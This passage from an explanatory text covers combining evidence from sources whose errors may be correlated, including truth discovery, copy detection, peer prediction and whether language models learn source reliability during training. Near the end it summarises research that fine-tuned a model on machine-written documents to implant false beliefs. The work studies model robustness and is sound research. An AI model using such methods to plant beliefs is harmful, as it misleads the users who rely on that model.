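For numerical estimates there is a simple way to measure the loss. Suppose that n sources are equally accurate and that the correlation between any two sources' errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Let σ² be the variance of one source's error. The variance of the error in their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent sources would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

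m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) compared dependent sources with an equivalent number of independent ones to show how quickly dependence reduces the value of extra sources. Ten sources with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. As sources are added, the equivalent number approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.5, no number of sources is worth as much as two independent ones.

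| Correlation between errors | 10 sources | 100 sources | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | Unlimited |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Even a correlation of 0.1, which might be hard to notice, reduces a hundred sources to about nine.

Correlations between real experts are often much higher. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its advertising pages from the same five facts, the average correlation was 0.60. These figures suggest that asking many experts is rarely worthwhile, but they need careful interpretation. The *Time* figure compares forecasts, not their errors. Good forecasters agree partly because they are right, so putting 0.60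 into the formula would exaggerate how much their mistakes had in common.

A less accurate source can be more useful to add than a more accurate one if its errors are less correlated with those of the sources you already have. Suppose one estimate has a typical error of 10. Averaging it with an equally accurate estimate whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the first would reduce the typical error only to 9.5. Averaging it instead with an uncorrelated estimate that has a typical error of 12 would reduce it to 7.8. The parent who has read five British pages would probably learn more from an American page than from a sixth British one, even if the American page were a little less accurate.

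### When people hear each other's answers

In most real groups, people hear what others think before they answer. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested the effect of this by asking 144 students in Zurich factual questions about geography and crime, five times each. Between rounds, some students saw the others' estimates or the average, and some saw neither. Students who saw the others' answers became more confident and their estimates moved closer together, but their average didn't become more accurate.

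If the three people who estimated 90, 110 and 130 hear the average and adopt it, for example, they will all say 110. The crowd's error is still 10, but the variance is now zero. An outsider who sees three identical answers could easily take them for strong evidence, although nobody has learned anything new about the question.

This leaves two of the three no worse off and brings the third much closer to the truth. In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, Farrell (2011) similarly argued that the students' own estimates had improved in the Zurich experiment. So whether social influence is harmful depends partly on whether you are in the crowd or trying to learn from it.

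Seeing other people's estimates can make a group more accurate. In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) put people into online networks where they could see their neighbours' estimates. When everyone had the same number of neighbours, the group's average became more accurate, because the people with the worst estimates tended to revise them most. For example, if three people's average is 10 too high and one of them lowers their estimate from 130 to 110, the average is then only about 3 too high. But when one person was at the centre of the network, the group moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

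Discussion may improve accuracy even more than silent copying. Navajas and colleagues (2018) asked an audience of 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, first individually and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, they report that the average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers. People could exchange reasons within their group, but the groups were separate, so the researchers could still average over different mistakes.

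Together, these experiments show that a learner who sees only the final answers can't judge their accuracy from how closely they agree. It would help to know what people thought before they talked, and whether the ones who changed their minds were the ones who knew least. The experiments don't show that people should avoid hearing each other's answers.

### Do followers add anything?

Goldman has a general argument about when a second person's agreement counts. Suppose that X and Y both believe a claim. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is the product of two ratios:

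[P(X believes it, if true) / P(X believes it, if false)] × [P(Y believes it, if X does and it is true) / P(Y believes it, if X does and it is false)]

The first ratio measures the evidence from X alone, and the second measures what Y adds. If X is a guru and Y is a slavish follower, Y is certain to agree with X whether the claim is true or false, so the second ratio is 1 and Y adds nothing. A follower who adopts only 80% of the guru's opinions, or 40%, still adds nothing if they are as likely to adopt a false opinion as a true one. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

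A novice can be wrong to follow the majority of experts. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew roughly how each side formed its beliefs would have no reason to side with the creationists. He assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than the scientists do. Testimony from a smaller group can easily be better evidence if its members are more reliable and more independent.

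Coady replies that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the guru and rumour examples aren't convincing. One possible objection to Goldman is that people who can't judge a question may still be good at judging whom to believe about it. If so, a layperson can reasonably accept the majority view among climate scientists, even if most of them rely on a few colleagues.

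Goldman's formula can accommodate this. Suppose a leader is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or bad, meaning right 50% of the time, and you start at even odds on the claim. The leader's word makes you 70% sure. Someone who knows the leader's record would follow a good leader with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.4. Seeing this person follow the leader should raise the chance that the leader is good from a half to two-thirds, and your belief in the claim to 77%. A second such follower who chose separately would raise it to 82%. No number of followers could raise it above 90%, because they are evidence only that the leader is good, and even a good leader is wrong 10% of the time. Goldman's slavish followers add nothing, since they would have followed any leader.

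Lackey goes further and rejects the principle that a completely dependent belief adds no support. In Barnett's version of the problem, you are cheating in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the other, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Lackey argues that if Chad relied on Beth autonomously, meaning he checked her answer or at least considered whether she was any good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. If he merely parroted her, he wasn't her equal as a reasoner, which explains, without any special principle about dependence, why his answer is worthless.

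Lackey is right about the first kind of copying. Suppose Beth is right 80% of the time and Chad catches half of her mistakes. He always agrees with her when she is right but only half the time when she is wrong, so his agreement doubles the odds that she is right and raises the probability from 80% to 89%. But I would hesitate to call Chad's belief completely dependent in that case, and Barnett doesn't call it that either.

 

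The second kind is harder for Lackey. Parroting may make Chad a worse reasoner, but it leaves him exactly as accurate as Beth, so anyone who judges sources by accuracy still needs some principle to discount his answer. The chicken case is harder still, because the millions who watch the strut are as rational and accurate as Dawn, yet together they count as only one source. Barnett's own principle is that one belief depends completely on another if you could have predicted the first with certainty from the second.

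As Barnett recognises, a second answer doesn't count as more evidence just because you can't predict it with certainty from the first. Suppose Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless it lands on six, in which case he writes down the opposite. You can't be certain what he will write, but once you have seen Beth's answer, his adds no evidence. Goldman's ratio deals with this case directly, since the die is just as likely to land on six whether Beth is right or wrong.

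Partial dependence is less controversial. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate Lackey's view with two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. Each relies on the book but also uses their own expertise to assess it, so a novice has more reason to believe the conclusion than if only one of them had accepted it.

### When you don't know who copied whom

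A learner usually doesn't know how unfamiliar sources reached their answers. John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence to the contrary, we may treat experts' opinions as independent of one another, and so count how many experts hold each view. Goldman disagreed because people in the same field so often share influences.

A simple calculation supports Goldman. Suppose the parent's five pages all say that 900 mg a day is too much, and each is right 70% of the time on such questions. If the parent is certain that the pages are independent, the parent should be 98.6% sure that the dose is too high. If there is a 10% chance that all five come from one original, the parent should be only 87% sure, and if the chance is 50%, only 74%. Even a small suspicion of copying matters a lot because five pages are much more likely to agree if they are copies than if they are independent.

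Agreement on an unusual answer is stronger evidence, but one source may still have copied the other. The stranger described earlier, who might be reliable or might be picking raffle tickets at random, made you about 50% sure that ticket 37 had won. If a second such stranger independently names ticket 37, you should be 99% sure, since two people guessing at random would hardly ever pick the same losing ticket. But if there is a 10% chance that the second stranger is just repeating the first, you should be only 84% sure. Shared mistakes can sometimes reveal copying if there are enough answers to compare. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when a language model trains on many copies of a page.

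Copying is especially hard to trace through an intermediary. Pilditch and colleagues add a third friend, Danny, who listens to Alex and Jessie and then gives you only his own prediction. In their example, he predicts a storm with probability 0.7 if both friends do, 0.3 if neither does, and 0.5 if they disagree. His prediction then supports a storm equally strongly whether Alex and Jessie heard the same forecast or separate ones. Pilditch and colleagues say this is because they described Danny the same way in both cases, but it depends on the particular probabilities. If Danny predicts a storm only when both friends do, then after he predicts one, you should be 82% sure of a storm if Alex and Jessie heard separate forecasts and 76% sure if they heard the same one.

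Their wider worry still stands, because you would need to know both where Danny's friends got their information and how he combines what he hears. A parent reading a page that summarises "several medical sites" is in the same position, and can't tell from the summary whether those sites had one source or several.

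## Can reliability be estimated without knowing the right answers?

A learner can estimate how reliable each source is from how often each pair of sources agrees over many questions. This takes at least three sources, and their mistakes must be unrelated. Agreement on a single question isn't enough, because the learner can't tell whether the sources are accurate or have copied each other.

Suppose three weather sites forecast rain or no rain every day, and you compare their forecasts without finding out what the weather was. Sites A and B agree on 74% of days, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. Assume the forecasts are conditionally independent given the weather, and that each site is as accurate on wet days as on dry ones.

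Two sites agree when both are right or both are wrong. If A is right with probability p and B with probability q, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). The algebra is simpler if b stands for twice a site's probability of being right, minus 1, so that b is 1 for a perfect site and 0 for one that guesses. Then:

b(A) × b(B) = 2 × (how often A and B agree) − 1

This product is 0.48 for A and B, 0.16 for A and C, and 0.12 for B and C. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of b(A):

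b(A)² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64

So b(A) is 0.8, which means Site A is right 90% of the time. Then b(B) is 0.6 and b(C) is 0.2, so Site B is right 80% of the time and Site C 60%.

But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. Three sites that were right on 10%, 20% and 40% of days would agree with each other as often as these do. The learner therefore has to assume that the sources are, on the whole, better than chance.

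Two sites wouldn't be enough. An agreement rate of 74% fits one site that is right 90% of the time and another that is right 80%, but it also fits two sites that are each right about 85% of the time. A short record can also produce impossible estimates. Over 100 days, B and C could easily agree on 53 days instead of 56, which would make b(A)² 1.28, even though b can't be more than 1.

Copying distorts the estimates more. Suppose site A is right 90% of the time, site B is right 60% of the time, and site C copies B. A agrees with each of the others on 58% of days, while B and C always agree. The same calculation then gives an estimated accuracy of 58% for A and 100% for B and C.

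### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

Real sources often have more than two answers to choose from, and may recognise some answers better than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this for patient records, where the true entry may be unknown. Their model gives each source an error table, which lists the probability that the source will give each answer, for each possible correct answer. For the site that answers "yes" to everything, the probability of "yes" is 100% whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no".

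*DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips that people labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, used the algorithm to combine their labels. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the correct answer to each question, usually from how many sources gave each answer.
2. Treat those estimates as true, and work out each source's error table.
3. Use the error tables and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer to each question.
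4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results barely change.

After the first round, the answers are usually probabilities. If a site forecast rain for a day and the current estimate of the chance of rain that day is 70%, step 2 counts the forecast as 0.7 of a correct one.

In the original weather example, with a long enough record, Site A agrees with the majority on 88% of days, B on 86% and C on 70%. C's figure is too high because its own vote helps determine the majority. One round of recalculation lowers it to 63%, and after many rounds of this procedure, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", the estimates settle at 90% for A, 80% for B and 60% for C.

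It can also be overconfident. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that it often sets probabilities in the error tables to exactly 0 or 1. A source estimated never to make a certain mistake could then overrule any number of others. Their software avoids this by adding the equivalent of about eight imaginary earlier ratings for each possible correct answer, 60% of them right. This also assumes that sources beat chance when there are few possible answers. The version in *SkillAggregation* (2024) similarly starts every source's accuracy between 50% and 100%.

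The Dawid–Skene algorithm works well when its assumptions hold. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) simulated 13 independent sources whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 92%. On 160 questions, a majority vote was right 97.8% of the time and Dawid–Skene 99.2%. Researchers still use the algorithm on real data. *BayesPath* (2026) used a variant to find, without the correct labels, the main mistakes of an AI system that identifies tissue from microscope slides, such as mistaking heart for muscle. *ExeCRE* (2026) uses it to rate programs written by a language model, based on how their outputs agree.

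### Truth discovery on the web

Estimating true answers and source reliabilities together in this way is called truth discovery. TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu published in 2007, applied the idea to websites. It also lets similar answers support each other, so a list of a book's authors with one name misspelled still counts partly in favour of the correct list.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, tested several methods on listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results for 100 books against the covers. The most common answer was right for 71 books, and TruthFinder's answer was right for 83. Without its rule about similar answers, TruthFinder also got only 71 right. That version estimated that the shops were right 91% of the time on average, but the real figure was 54% for the shops with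 enough books to check.

Google tried truth discovery on a much larger scale. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) used 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from web pages. By default they assumed each page was right 80% of the time, and worked out how probable each fact was. They then re-estimated each page's accuracy as the average probability of its facts, and repeated the process.

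The extraction software made far more mistakes than the pages contained. In the paper's example, four pages give Barack Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. Five extraction programs read these pages and return "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times. Google's model estimated the programs' errors separately from the pages' errors, so that a program's misreading wouldn't count against the page.

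The model produced trust scores for about 119 million pages. The researchers examined 100 websites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, off the site's topic or badly extracted, not because they were false. Only 20 of the 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is among the links on the web. Of 15 celebrity gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. So the trust scores measured something other than popularity. The model still treated websites as independent, and the researchers left copying between billions of pages as an open problem.

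### Finding copies by their mistakes

Independent sources rarely make the same unusual mistake, and *Integrating Conflicting Data* uses this to estimate whether one source copied another. Suppose that sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. Each question the two sources both answer then changes the odds that one copied the other as follows:

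| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Odds of copying multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 64% | 76.8% | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | 400 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7.2% | 0.2 |

If you initially thought there was a 20% chance of copying, a single shared mistake would raise the odds of copying to 100 to 1. But if each question had only two possible wrong answers, a shared mistake would multiply the odds by only about 8. The method therefore needs questions with many possible wrong answers, such as who wrote a particular book.

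The algorithm can't count shared mistakes unless it has an estimate of which answers are wrong, so it alternates between estimating the right answers and estimating which sources copied. In the paper's example, five sources list where five researchers work. Two of them copied a third, with a few slips, and these three sources outvote the correct answer for three researchers. They agree even on answers that the algorithm currently estimates to be wrong, which reveals the copying. Ignoring the copies corrects two of the three answers. The remaining answer is then a three-way tie, which the algorithm resolves correctly by giving more weight to the more accurate source.

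On the bookshop data, estimating each shop's accuracy but ignoring copying gave the right authors for 79 of the 100 books. Allowing for copying but not accuracy gave 83, allowing for both gave 87, and also considering similarity between answers gave 89. The method identified 508 pairs of shops that were probably linked. A vote among just the ten shops that others seemed to copy most was right 58% of the time, so these shops weren't especially good sources.

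*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (2015) tested these methods on flight times and stock prices. The flight data, with 38 sources and over 1,200 flights, was still used as a test in *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models* (2026). For flights, the most common answer was right 86.4% of the time, while TruthFinder was right 79.3% of the time. Several groups of sites shared their data, including one group of four that was right only 53% of the time. TruthFinder and similar methods treated agreement within these groups as a sign of accuracy, then gave lower reliability scores to the sites that disagreed with them. The method that checked for copying was right 94.3% of the time.

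For stock prices, the same method scored 89.2%, slightly below the 90.8% for simple voting. It mistook figures very close to the truth for shared errors, and so found copying where there was none. In a sample of stock disagreements, 46% arose because sites used the same term for different things, such as "dividend" for a quarterly or a yearly amount. Truth discovery that assumes one true answer per question can't handle this properly, and it would have the same difficulty with the British and American limits on paracetamol.

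A determined group can also evade copy detection. In the 2009 simulations by Dong and colleagues, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one falsifier couldn't overturn one true answer. Four sources could, however, if they were right about everything else and copied only 80% of the time. Like the financial adviser with twenty good tips, they had earned trust on questions where they had no reason to lie. The same kind of group needed more than 700 members to falsify five answers.

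### When the largest group is wrong

Berti-Equille, who had worked on the bookshop study, returned to the problem in 2026 with language models as the sources. She used 13 AI agents built on five models. Six ran on the same weak model and were right on 43% to 49% of 160 exam questions, while four ran on a stronger one and were right on 76% to 83%. A plain vote was right on 62.4% of the questions, and Dawid–Skene on only 50%. Dawid–Skene matched the weak group's most common answer on 98.8% of questions, and it tended to rank less accurate agents above more accurate ones (its ranking had a rank correlation of −0.62 with their true accuracy).

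Looking for shared mistakes doesn't solve this, because if the group is large enough, its wrong answers become the provisional truth used to identify mistakes. Berti-Equille added simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answers to a set of school science questions. Correcting for shared mistakes left accuracy at about 46%. Grouping the agents by their underlying model and giving each group about one vote in total kept accuracy at about 86%, because the grouping didn't depend on any agent's answers.

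Grouping by model also raised accuracy on the exam questions to 71.6%. But the remedy depends on the largest group being weaker than the rest. Among random subsets of her agents where this was true, grouping beat a plain vote 98% of the time. When the largest group was the most accurate, grouping did worse than a plain vote 84% of the time because it discarded good votes. She tried two statistics for distinguishing these situations without the correct answers, and neither was reliable. Her agents were small models, and larger ones may have less in common, but agreement within a group can look the same whether the group is right or wrong.

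*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that truth discovery and copy detection repeatedly process the whole collection of reports. That doesn't suit AI agents that share a memory, because they need a decision about each new entry as it arrives.

### Asking sources to predict each other

Another approach, peer prediction, scores a source by how much its report helps predict what others will report. In the weather example, if wet and dry days are equally common, you would expect Site B to forecast rain half the time. The probability that B forecasts rain rises to 74% if Site A does, but only to 56% if Site C does. So A gets a higher score than C, although nobody has checked the weather. A site that forecast rain every day would score zero, because its forecast wouldn't help predict anyone else's.

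*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies this to language models. One model predicts another's answer, and the model under test scores well if its own answer improves that prediction. The paper reports that the method resists deception, but a model can score well without telling the truth. If Site A always reversed its forecasts, they would predict Site B's just as well. If all three sites based their forecasts on the same coin toss each morning, the forecasts would predict each other perfectly but contain no information about the weather.

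Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, ask people to give their own answer and predict what share of other people will give each answer. Their algorithm chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted. Unlike Dawid–Skene, the algorithm needs only one question.

Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because they know Philadelphia is a large, historic city in the state. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be in the minority, while the "yes" voters expect nearly everyone to agree with them. As a result, "no", the right answer, gets more votes than predicted.

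To show why predictions are necessary, Prelec and colleagues compare this with whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. They describe ideal voters who all follow Bayes' rule and know how common each answer would be if the claim were true or false. The votes and the voters' confidence are the same for both questions, but the predictions are different:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
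|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

No method that used only votes and confidence could get both questions right. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) explains that when voters' predictions of how others will vote are also used, the probability of choosing the correct answer approaches 100% as an ideal crowd grows, even if its members are on average less accurate than random guessers.

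Real people don't follow the model exactly, but the method still made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices. On state capitals alone, it made 48% fewer. The art questions show why a majority can do worse than its members. The average art professional had a 30% chance of putting a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Most professionals knew that expensive works are rare, and a vote counts that shared knowledge once for each of them.

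On general knowledge questions, the method made only 14% fewer errors. People's predictions were mostly close to an even split, so they could rarely overturn the majority. The method also doesn't help when the evidence is misleading and nobody knows better. For example, if nobody in the crowd had heard of Harrisburg, there would be no informed minority to find.

The algorithm assumes that people answer sincerely, as *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes. If some voters in the Columbia example colluded to vote "no" while predicting that everyone would vote "yes", they would need to be just over a quarter of the crowd to win a majority vote, but only just over a fifth to make "no" surprisingly popular. The method can therefore be easier to manipulate than an ordinary vote.

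Prelec's earlier Bayesian truth serum is meant to discourage this by rewarding honest answers. It scores predictions for accuracy, and scores each answer by the logarithm of the ratio of its actual vote share to its predicted share. In the Philadelphia example, "no" gets 33% of the votes against a prediction of 19%, for a score of about 0.56, while "yes" scores about −0.19. Colluders would lose points for their false predictions, but if enough of them voted for an answer that others didn't expect, they could gain points for it. Someone who cared more about the outcome than the score could also ignore the reward.

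### What a few checked answers can repair

All these methods use only the sources' reports, so ruling out a shared error takes outside evidence. A few checked answers can be enough. In the weather example, agreement rates alone couldn't show whether Site A was right 90% or 10% of the time. If you look out of the window on three days and A is right each time, the odds of 90% over 10% increase by a factor of 729. When C copied B, the calculation gave both of them perfect accuracy, which one confirmed mistake would disprove.

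Checked answers made a large difference in the web tests too. For flights, TruthFinder rose from 79.3% to 95.7% when it used each site's measured accuracy instead of estimating it, and every other method also beat simple voting. Google's researchers roughly halved their model's average squared error, from 0.105 to 0.054, by starting it with facts from Freebase, a public database. Both tests probably exaggerate the benefit, since the researchers used the same reference answers to measure the sources and to score the results.

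Human labels are especially important when there are only two sources, because many different pairs of reliabilities could produce the same agreement rate. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid–Skene to combine two language models' judgments about how programmers had used AI. It started the algorithm from 400 answers by human annotators.

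How a learner uses the checked answers also matters. Berti-Equille gave her own algorithm the correct answers to between 1% and 20% of the exam questions and had it estimate the rest. This changed its accuracy on the other questions by at most 0.1 percentage points, because each checked question added only one observation about each agent. Using the checked questions to find the best agent and then following that agent alone worked much better. With 20 checked questions, this approach was right about 80% of the time, compared with 71% for her best method of grouping by model. Even five checked questions were enough to do better than grouping on the exam questions.

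The parent could similarly check each page's doses for other common medicines against a pharmacist's reference book. The reference book is testimony too, but a page with several wrong doses would lose the parent's trust even if four other pages had copied it.

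## Do language models learn which sources to believe during training?

Training adjusts a language model's parameters only to make it better at predicting text. It has no separate step for checking a dose against a pharmacist's reference book or for assessing who wrote a page. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the text that came next. Suppose a page gives the daily maximum for paracetamol as 90 mg per kilogram, and the model assigned "90" a probability of 0.2. The penalty is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms), whether a hospital or a crank wrote the page.

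A model that only matched frequencies would give every page equal weight. If 3,000 pages gave a limit of 60 mg and 1,000 gave a limit of 90 mg, it would assign "60" a probability of 75%, even if all 3,000 were copies of one page. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy for language models, notes that developers pretrain models on documents without information about their origin. Unless developers add something like each page's web address, a model has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style.

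### Why a model might still notice its sources

Detecting that a text is unreliable can help a model predict what comes next. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that false statements tend to appear together. After a sentence calling the moon landing a hoax, a model should predict better if it raises the probability of a sentence saying the Earth is flat.

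They worked out how much this helps in a simple case. Each training text contains two facts, which are both correct with probability ρ and otherwise both random. If there are very many possible wrong answers, a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading saves this many bits on the second fact, on average:

saving = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit if half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Small models trained on such texts first memorised the facts and later developed an internal signal that separated true texts from false ones.

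It is less clear how strongly falsehoods cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But those labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so they are weak evidence of how often the article itself is wrong.

A model can also favour correct answers without any information about sources, if the errors are inconsistent with each other. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on 5,000 maths problems, giving each problem once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%. When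 the errors all followed one false rule, the model gave the correct solution 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall to the length of the answers. Smaller models did not favour the correct solution in either case.

Copying causes a similar problem in truth discovery, where consistent errors are the hardest to remove. But consistency can't be the whole explanation, because models slightly favoured the truth over a different false rule that was also applied consistently. Krestnikov also ran two experiments to test whether models favour correct answers because those answers are easier to compress, and neither supported the idea.

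### Two random tags

A language model could learn to predict that one false claim will usually follow another on a conspiracy site without learning to disbelieve those claims, so it might still repeat them when someone asks a question elsewhere. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from its later statements. They describe their result as the first unambiguous demonstration that ordinary training can change how a model learns in this way.

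"Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources" describes an experiment that fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people. Most of the names were replaced with random aliases, so a question might ask what "xyz" did, with the answer "queen". Separate documents, called definitions, linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, each standing for a different source. The tags were random strings of six characters, so the model couldn't have learned anything about them before fine-tuning.

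The training had two stages:

1. The model saw definitions along with questions and answers about the same aliases. Definitions with the reliable tag always fitted the answers. Definitions with the unreliable tag never did. One might link "abc" to Socrates, for example, while the answers had "abc" living in the UK.
2. The model saw definitions of new aliases, with both tags, but no questions or answers about them.

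The researchers then asked questions about the new aliases and counted how often the model's answer exactly matched one that was true of the person named in the definition. Only the tags distinguished the two groups of definitions, so any consistent difference had to come from what the model had learned about the tags in the first stage.

The model did better on questions about aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs, each with new random strings. The model had learned both groups of definitions about equally well as text, since its training loss was almost identical for both, but it made more use of those tagged reliable when answering questions.

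This works like outcome-based updating, with the questions and answers as the outcomes, although nobody programmed the model to keep a record of each source. When the researchers made each tag right half the time, the tags had no effect. The effect grew as the tags became more informative. When they were 95% informative, the tag mattered more than the answers the model had seen, so the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag.

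Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters and was larger in bigger models. Some of that growth may be because bigger models had learned more about the people, since a model can't detect a wrong definition unless it has learned, for example, that Socrates didn't live in the UK. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in other language models and an image classifier, and a weak version in a small model they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

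The researchers also asked the model directly who each new alias was, and here the gap between the two tags was wider. But the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which it had never seen in the first stage, than on those with the reliable tag. A sensible learner shouldn't trust an unknown source more than one that has always been right. The researchers can't explain this result, though the model did do better with the reliable tag when they combined the two stages into one. At least on this question, the model seems to have learned to discount the unreliable tag more than it learned to trust the reliable one.

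They also have no firm explanation of the main effect. One possibility is that after the first stage, parameter changes that make a reliable definition more probable also tend to make the matching answers more probable. They measured the parameter changes that favored the definitions and those that favored the answers, and the two pointed in more similar directions for the reliable tag. The model may also store the two kinds of definition differently and draw on one kind more often. It probably doesn't retrieve the source when it answers, because a simple classifier couldn't identify from the model's internal activity which tag had introduced an alias.

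### Related results with named sources and styles

Sources with ordinary names can have a larger effect. *Taken out of context* (2023) fine-tuned models on information from two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, and varied how often each was right. When one source was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models followed the more reliable one 92% of the time. When the rates were 90% and 10%, they followed it every time. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets this result and the one with random tags as a kind of inference, in which a model uses the facts to work out how reliable each source must have been.

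However, the models may have been tracking agreement instead of truth. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people, with two conflicting sets of facts about each person written in different styles. The model gave the higher probability to the newspaper version over the novel version in 63.9% of comparisons, and to well-spelled text over badly spelled text in 59.5%. It still favored the newspaper version when the test sentences were written like a novel, so it wasn't just matching the style of the test.

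Li and colleagues then attributed conflicting facts to two groups of invented newspapers, and added biographies that supported one group or the other. The model had almost no preference when the support was equal, but when it was unequal, the model came to prefer the group that usually agreed with the majority, even about people with no supporting biography. The same method could erase or reverse the model's preference for newspaper style over novels.

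The people were invented, so neither group of newspapers was more accurate. The model learned which source agreed with the rest of its training data. Such agreement is a good guide to reliability if most of the data is right and independent, but it could also lead the model to trust a group of sites that copied each other's errors.

### False documents from credible people

If models learn to trust reliable sources, a false claim should be more convincing when it comes with good credentials. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found little sign of this. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that all supported one false claim. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They did this for 24 false claims, ranging from conceivable news stories to "egregious"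 claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The training often worked very well. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the wrong temperature when it wrote software for an oven. It usually stood by the claim even when another model argued against the claim or the researchers told it that it had just been trained on something false.

To test whether credibility mattered, the researchers rewrote the documents. One version replaced the fictional people and institutions with well-known, respected ones, another used believable fictional ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of authority. The three versions were about equally effective at instilling belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

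The content mattered much more. The researchers started with documents that were vague, contradicted the story they were meant to support, and still had placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Making the documents consistent with the story, or having them support the claim more directly, greatly strengthened the model's belief, while making them more realistic had much less effect.

Telling the model that the documents were false had surprisingly little effect. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false, and in another version they also listed which parts were untrue. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but made little or no difference to more plausible ones. Yet when asked whether such a document was trustworthy, the model easily recognised that it wasn't.

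The researchers did find one way to prevent belief. They replaced the documents with conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend that false claims were true. The model trained on these conversations didn't treat the claims as true when the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that it learned to play a role without changing its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document didn't fully prevent belief.

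### How Bayesian is this?

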